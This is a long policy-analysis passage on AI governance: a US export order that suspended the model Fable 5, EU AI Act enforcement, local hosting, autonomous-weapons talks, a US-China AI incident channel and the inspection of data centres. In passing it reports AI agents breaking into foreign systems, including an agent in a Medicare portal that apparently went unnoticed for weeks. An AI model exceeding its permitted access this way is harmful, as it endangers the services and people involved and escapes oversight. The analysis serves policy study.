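Without a published standard, outsiders cannot distinguish a safety order from a punishment. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and who would decide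 on restoring access. Two of them, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced bills in July that would at least set conditions for such orders.

The order also gave the government more power over other companies. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can choose to show officials a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without Lutnick having to send a letter.

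### Who could decide

The table applies the five-question test to the decision to take Fable 5 offline on 12 June.

| | Commerce Department | Anthropic | Governments and users abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claimed, but untested in court | None to keep serving foreigners without a licence | None |
| Information | The Amazon report and an unpublished assessment | Good on the model, poor on the government's evidence | None beforehand |
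| Time | Chose its own deadline | Roughly 90 minutes | None |
| Competence | Yes, if officials consulted CAISI first | Yes | Some; Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the safeguards |
| A stop that works | Yes, through Anthropic | Yes, but only for everyone at once | Only at home |

The Commerce Department comes closest to passing. A named official decided to stop a hosted model, and it stopped worldwide that evening, much faster than OpenAI stopped its own agents in July. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick answers to the American president, Congress and courts, and a hospital in Nairobi cannot appeal to any of them, except perhaps by suing in Washington.

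Foreign governments could have blocked Fable 5 at home, but in June they had no way to keep it running. A country that depends on a foreign model needs both powers, but the test of control covers only the power to stop a system. Defenders were quickly affected, and within two days of the order more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka argues that the order would have done much less damage if Anthropic had collected its users' nationality. That is true for Americans, but foreigners would have lost access anyway, and perhaps for longer. Much of the pressure on Lutnick came from an American plaintiff, members of Congress and people at American companies, who would have had less reason to object if they had kept their own access. If developers start checking passports, the next order may be easier to aim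 at foreigners and easier to leave in place.

### Power over a market

The European Union has few frontier developers to give orders to, but foreign developers want to sell to its population of about 450 million. Its AI Act therefore applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

The Act also covers some foreign companies that sell nothing in the EU, if people there use their system's output. Suppose a firm in Nairobi uses AI to rank job applicants for a client in Rotterdam. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm may have to follow them, although Dutch officials would struggle to collect a fine in Kenya. To avoid this problem with general-purpose models, the Act requires their foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU who keeps their documents and deals with the Commission. Developers of free, open-weight models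 are exempt unless the models pose a "systemic risk".

The Act presumes such a risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, its reporting threshold. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

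The Commission can now proceed in steps:

1. It asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts. It can demand access to the model and its source code.
3. It can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
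4. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores such a measure.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion, or about 11 days' turnover. A rich company might choose to pay the fine rather than comply. Withdrawal would be a stronger threat, because it would end the model's European sales.

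The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or ordered a model off the market in its first months with these powers. Until August it had to rely mostly on persuasion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its voluntary code of practice in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Building a case that will survive in the EU's courts takes time, so a fine in the first year would be surprising.

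This procedure is closer to what Anthropic asked for in June. A provider gets reasons and can go to court, where judges may cancel or change a fine. But the steps would take far too long to stop an attack in progress, and a withdrawal would remove the model only from the EU. The Act also probably would not cover a model that a developer uses only for internal research. If an agent under test in San Francisco broke into a French health portal, as one did in Australia, the Commission might have no power over the model.

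### The Brussels effect and the empty shelf

EU rules can change products sold outside the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that must meet strict European rules may apply them everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. This happens when the European market is too large to give up, the regulator can enforce its rules, and the product is hard to split into European and non-European versions. Other governments may also copy the law, sometimes with the support of companies that already comply with it.

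After the EU required a common charging port on phones, Apple put that port on new iPhones worldwide, since a second production line would have been expensive. But when the EU made Apple accept rival app stores, Apple allowed them only there, because software can easily vary by country.

A hosted model is similarly easy to restrict by location. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy while the service continued elsewhere, and restored Italian access four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. Lutnick's order took effect worldwide because it distinguished users by nationality, which Anthropic could not see. An order that applied only to users in a particular country would probably have taken effect only in that country.

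A developer can limit a content filter or a release date to one region, but training is harder to vary by region. If the European Commission made a developer retrain a model to remove a dangerous ability, the developer would probably not maintain a second, more dangerous version for Brazil. A developer that tests a model for European regulators has also tested it for everyone else. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules on training, testing and the security of weights.

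The company can also leave the market. Suppose that special rules cost a developer $5 million a year in each country that adopts them. It would accept that cost in a market that earns it $400 million a year, but not in one that earns it $3 million. Kenya therefore has much less bargaining power than the EU, even if it adopts the same rules. Companies sometimes withhold models even from the EU. Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU, although the weights were available to download online.

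If a developer withholds a model from the European market, people abroad can still use it against Europeans, so a regulator that wants to make the model safer would rather have the developer stay in the market and comply.

### Does local hosting give control?

The June order alarmed European politicians. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be disconnected overnight. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, complained that Britain had responded to AI by building the brake, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Denmark's digital minister, Christina Egelund, admitted in Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock* that her country had "rather naively" bought into platforms it does not control. Denmark expects AI to save its public services at least 50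 million working hours by 2035.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and operate its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access to them through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks the necessary large data centres and electricity, and that Mistral, the leading French developer, has fallen far behind.

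Many businesses have compromised by choosing a "sovereign" cloud, which keeps their data in Europe but often runs on American technology. In May the French company Thales agreed to offer one in Germany with Google, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The degree of control these arrangements give depends on who owns the model and who runs the machines.

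| Arrangement | What a foreign government can do | What the local state can do |
|---|---|---|
| American model on an American company's servers in Frankfurt | Order the companies to cut off access | Close the data centre, but not keep the model running |
| American weights on German-owned machines, under licence | Forbid further use and updates, though the copy still runs | Stop the copy, or keep it running at the risk of American penalties |
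| Open-weight model on German-owned machines | Restrict new chips | Stop the copy or keep it running |
| German model on German-owned machines | Restrict new chips | All of this, and regulate training |

The first arrangement would not have helped in June. The order applied to foreign nationals wherever the servers were, and Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as well as on its own service. Leaving the weights with a German company would be safer in practice, but it would carry more legal risk because export controls apply more readily to weights than to other parts of a model. The order also covered transfers within a foreign country. Few frontier developers would hand over their weights anyway.

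A country can keep a service running with an open-weight model on local machines, though the model will be some months behind the frontier. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep publishing their weights. A national model removes this dependence, but it is expensive to train and still needs imported chips.

Contracts help less than Röttger hopes if they rest only on a developer's promise, because Anthropic could not have refused Lutnick's order by citing its customers' contracts. They can still require notice, refunds and a substitute model. A law firm's guide on Mondaq advised customers to find every tool that called the suspended models, including those inside other companies' products, and to check what each tool would switch to. Using two suppliers also helps, but less if both are American. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline,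 most customers could not get GPT-5.6 either.

Greater independence reduces safety. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can detect misuse and shut it down. If a copy runs on a private machine in Frankfurt, no one detects or stops misuse unless the operator does. Local hosting shifts control of the brake from a foreign company to a local one, which may have fewer engineers and less experience.

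For most countries, keeping a backup model is more realistic than building a national frontier model. A hospital in Nairobi could use a hosted foreign model for everyday work and keep a smaller open-weight model on its own machines for the few tasks that cannot wait. Its staff would have to practise switching, because an order like Lutnick's might give them 90 minutes to do it.

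## What states have agreed with one another

A hospital in Nairobi can prepare for another order like Lutnick's, but it has no influence over whether one comes. Kenya could gain that influence only through an agreement with the United States. States have discussed human control over machines since 2013, but most of their agreements only state principles, such as that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China have gone slightly further and promised each other a channel for reporting AI incidents. No agreement yet both requires the main AI powers to use brakes and lets somebody check that they do.

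### Thirteen years of talks on weapons

The longest negotiation, on autonomous weapons, takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate agreements called protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Campaigners want a new protocol on weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike.

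The CCW's members can ban a weapon before any army has used it on a large scale, as they did in 1995 with lasers designed to blind people. But its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. If each party had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only about 28% of the time. In practice, most objections come from states with something to lose, which here include the states that build the weapons. The advantage of consensus is that any proposal that passes has the consent of the major military powers.

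In September 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes these elements as a possible basis for a protocol that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The group's drafts from 2024 and 2025 had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates.

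The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Early on 21 November the conference settled on a compromise. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and in 2028 they will recommend what legal form it should take.

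Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The experts will now draft an instrument instead of discussing what one might contain, which is some progress. But they also work by consensus, so any state that objected to a treaty this year can do so again in 2028. The conference could not even review how well states apply the existing protocols, because states disagreed about procedure.

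### The case for a weapons treaty, and the case against

Supporters argue that a machine cannot make the judgements that the law of war requires. A commander must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, which is difficult if she does not know which target her weapon will strike, or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest, according to A News. The UN human rights office adds that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could acquire them.

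Opponents of a protocol reply that the law of war already covers these weapons. The United States has long argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise, and Russia has long argued that new rules would be premature. Both are right that an indiscriminate attack is illegal whatever carries it out. But existing law doesn't settle how much a commander has to know about a target that a machine will choose. A protocol would help most by settling that question.

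A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the states that most need restraining. The UN General Assembly could still adopt one, because no single state can block a vote there. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, by 154 votes to 3, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. But the United States never ratified that treaty, and Russia never signed it.

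Such treaties can still influence states that haven't joined, because manufacturers lose customers and armies that fight alongside members have to adapt. But members may leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Control or judgment

American policy avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control.

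The difference matters for a weapon like the Harpy, which searches an area for radars and attacks what it finds. A commander who studies the area, chooses the time and launches the Harpy has exercised judgment over the use of force. Under Article 36's 2013 standard, that would not be enough, because nobody has information about the particular target or starts the particular attack.

The American phrase has some merit, because a pilot can have full manual control of a missile and still make a terrible decision about where to send it. Ships also need defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. The directive also contains an evaluation point, since senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the word "appropriate" lets the organisation that wants the weapon set the standard. The Pentagon can waive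 the review when the military need is urgent, and it can rewrite the directive without asking Congress or another country.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 showed how little the directive rules out. Anthropic supplied models to the military but refused to let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon denied wanting to use them that way, but argued that the military, not the supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. When Anthropic kept refusing, the Pentagon blacklisted it.

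The Pentagon reasonably objected that voters can remove a government but have no say in Anthropic's contract terms, and that an army cannot easily plan around a supplier's changing views. Yet no American law bans fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful purpose" would have included them. The contract was therefore stricter, for one supplier's models, than anything the United States had accepted in Geneva. It was also easy to replace. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. It said the agreement preserved "human responsibility" for the use of force, though a person can be responsible for an attack without having chosen the target.

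Since then the Pentagon has planned for more autonomy. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and skills in warfare, but neither has passed.

### What two presidents promised

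In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It covers one decision that leaders already wanted to keep for themselves, so they gave up little by agreeing to it. It also leaves out the systems that warn of an attack. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's false alarm would make the decision himself, but his control would fail the five-question test on information and probably on time.

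Two years later President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and their agreement was broader but less definite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision AI makes, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

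In the same interview, Bessent described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who orders an invasion is involved in launching it, even if thousands of drones then choose their own targets. On that reading, the promise would permit nearly every weapon campaigners want to ban. Bessent spoke on the last scheduled day of the Geneva conference, where American diplomats were opposing talks on a treaty that could have defined human involvement.

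An oral promise can still be useful if officers take it seriously. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The two armies could begin by listing such scenarios together, since this wouldn't require either to inspect the other.

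### A channel for incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI, and the first round took place in September alongside trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to the White House later that month, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a separate channel for AI incidents. The announcement did not say when the channel would start. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that it also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

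Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger is an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a Chinese agent did to an American health portal what OpenAI's agent did to Medicare, it would call for a warning by Triolo's standard but probably not by Chan's.

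Triolo's version is better for safety, because a break-in that does little damage may be the only warning before one that does a lot. But it would produce more calls, and in each one the caller would reveal something to a rival about an unreleased model and about weaknesses in the caller's monitoring. Triolo thinks the channel could keep working through periods of tension if both sides protect such information.

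Each government also has to hear about an incident before it can warn the other:

time until the other state knows = time to notice + time to report + time to pass it on

Suppose a company takes 54 days to notice what its agent has done, as OpenAI may have with Medicare, and its government takes one day to pass on the report. If the company then takes the 15 days that Lieu's bill would allow for reporting, the other state learns of the incident after 70 days. A 48-hour limit would reduce this to 57 days. Stricter reporting would save 13 days, while better monitoring could save up to 54. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules that require their large AI companies to report serious incidents.

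The channel may be most useful for preventing retaliation. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call with technical records could correct this. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call and blame a runaway agent. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, but the state under attack couldn't tell from a phone call which had happened. It would need records from the developer and someone who could check that they were genuine.

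A channel also works only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue is also vulnerable to other disputes, because it is part of the trade talks and led by the same officials. On 16 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. China objected, but the two presidents still met three days later.

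In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier listed uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both sides then confirmed the next round for 27 November, Taiwan's United Daily News reported. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or what it produced.

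### Why Xi asks for control and Trump refuses brakes

At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump had said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Their positions are closer than these quotes suggest, because Xi named no system that China would stop, and Trump also said he wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

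China's government presents AI as the common wealth of humanity and wants rules about it to be made mainly at the United Nations. When reporters asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, the foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles, the Chinese news site Sina reported on 16 November. This position also suits China's interests, because China would have more influence in the UN than in a group of American allies, and slower American development would give Chinese companies time to catch up. Xi may still be sincere about the risk, since his party depends on controlling the country and has reason to fear a technology that nobody can direct.

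Trump refuses brakes mainly because he sees AI development as a race. According to Frudd, he told reporters after returning from China that "whoever wins SI wins". He also said he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and he opposes what he calls globalist regulation. He considers the technology almost completely good, though he told the Shenzhen summit that "we have to watch it".

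His argument about the race is strong against a brake that only the United States uses, but much weaker if both countries use one, because the country that is ahead keeps its lead if both stop at the same time. It would still need to know that its rival had really stopped. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as current relations allow, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. If he is right, neither government will accept a joint brake on trust, and the dispute will be about inspection instead.

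### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, has written a treaty on AI that would be legally binding. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan. A state that signs is not bound until it also ratifies. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025, too few signatories had ratified it.

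The convention's rule on oversight is much less detailed than Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Each state must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", suited to the context and the risks. States must also require people to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider a ban or moratorium on some uses. The convention does not require a stop button, a trained overseer or a particular power to override a system.

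The treaty's exceptions matter at least as much as its duties. National defence falls outside the treaty, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, a state can either apply the treaty's duties or address the risks in some other way. Research on unreleased systems is exempt unless testing them could interfere with human rights. If an agent broke into a health service during a test, the treaty might apply, but the company's own government would have to decide that it did.

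Members will report on what they have done and meet to discuss it. No court or inspector enforces the convention, so it would bind states but do little to verify their conduct. It is still worth having as a framework, and countries outside Europe can join. Kenya could use it to insist that a richer member explain how it oversees systems that affect Kenyans. But China has not signed it, and the Council expelled Russia in 2022.

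### What a binding agreement would need

An agreement on brakes must specify what triggers them, who is notified, who checks compliance and what happens to a state that cheats. The table compares the American-Chinese channel, the inspection system for nuclear material and one possible agreement on AI.

| | US-China incident channel | Nuclear inspection | A possible agreement on brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
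| Trigger | Not specified | Missing or undeclared nuclear material | An agent enters a foreign system without permission, or a training run passes a set size |
| Notice | Promised, with no deadline | Regular declarations by each state | Within 48 hours, to every affected state |
| Inspection | None announced | Visits, cameras, seals and samples | Visits to data centres and checks on chips |
| Response to a breach | None announced | Referral to the UN Security Council | Loss of chips, market access or the other side's restraint |

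The trigger has to be something that both sides would recognise. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. A test of dangerous abilities is more relevant, but a laboratory in San Francisco may not define "Critical" in the same way as one in Hangzhou. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is therefore important, because a treaty based on test results will cause disputes from the start if two laboratories get different results for the same model.

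The rules for reporting nuclear accidents are a good precedent for an agreement to report AI incidents. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. By the end of October, a treaty was in force requiring states to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could affect them. An AI agreement could copy much of its text. However, radiation sets off alarms abroad, whereas nobody in Australia noticed the agent in the Medicare portal, so a state would have a much better chance of hiding an AI incident.

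Responding to a breach may be the hardest part. A nuclear case can go to the Security Council, which has imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea, but the United States and China can each veto any measure against themselves. That leaves each to punish the other. America's most obvious threat is to withhold chips, and it already withholds its best ones. It could offer to sell more of them as a reward for compliance, but Congress is moving to tighten restrictions. Otherwise the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be that the other side also stops keeping it. This may be enough to deter a breach if both governments fear the technology more than they want to win.

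### Inspecting data centres

Several groups have studied how one state could check another's compliance with an AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, describes six approaches. Three use hardware, either security features inside the chips (such as attestation) or separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example whistleblowers who can safely report a violation to the other side. According to the report, some of the technology does not exist yet, and the rest needs testing against determined cheats.

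Using six approaches makes sense because none is reliable alone. If each independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 98% of violations. But a government that controls the building might defeat all three kinds of hardware with the same trick, and counting those three as one lowers the figure to 94%. The approaches that rely on people also work less well in a country where informing a foreign inspector could lead to prison.

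The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, proposed a much stricter treaty in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the 30% utilisation used earlier, a hidden cluster of exactly 16 chips would need nearly seven years to reach the banned amount. Ten such clusters working together could reach it in about eight months, if linking them didn't slow them down. Sixteen chips fit into two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to look for equipment the size of a kitchen appliance. The proposal is consistent with the institute's view that one mistake could kill everyone, but a government that doubts this is unlikely to accept searches on that scale.

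Supporters of AI inspection often compare it with inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors count, seal, film and sample it. The comparison works well for large clusters of chips, since inspectors could also count the chips and compare the number sold with the number installed.

Inspection works badly for AI models. Inspectors can tell if eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb, are missing from a store. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so counting wouldn't reveal the copy. Instruments can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but not what a computation is for. To learn that, inspectors would have to see more of the work itself, and developers and armies would fear that they were spies. Inspection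 is even harder for autonomous weapons, for many of the same reasons. A drone that asks for permission before it fires may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting, which its owner can change after the inspector leaves.

Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required nuclear inspections in states that do not have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers decide for themselves what inspectors may see. An AI treaty on the same model would require inspections of data centres in Nairobi but not in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, where most of the danger would arise.

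A closer parallel is New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each could make 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, and they exchanged thousands of notifications about the movement of missiles and bombers. So rivals can agree to inspect each other when both think an unlimited race is worse. But missiles and bombers are much easier to count than copies of a program, and the two countries had decades of practice from earlier treaties. Even with these advantages, the inspections were vulnerable to other disputes between them. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.
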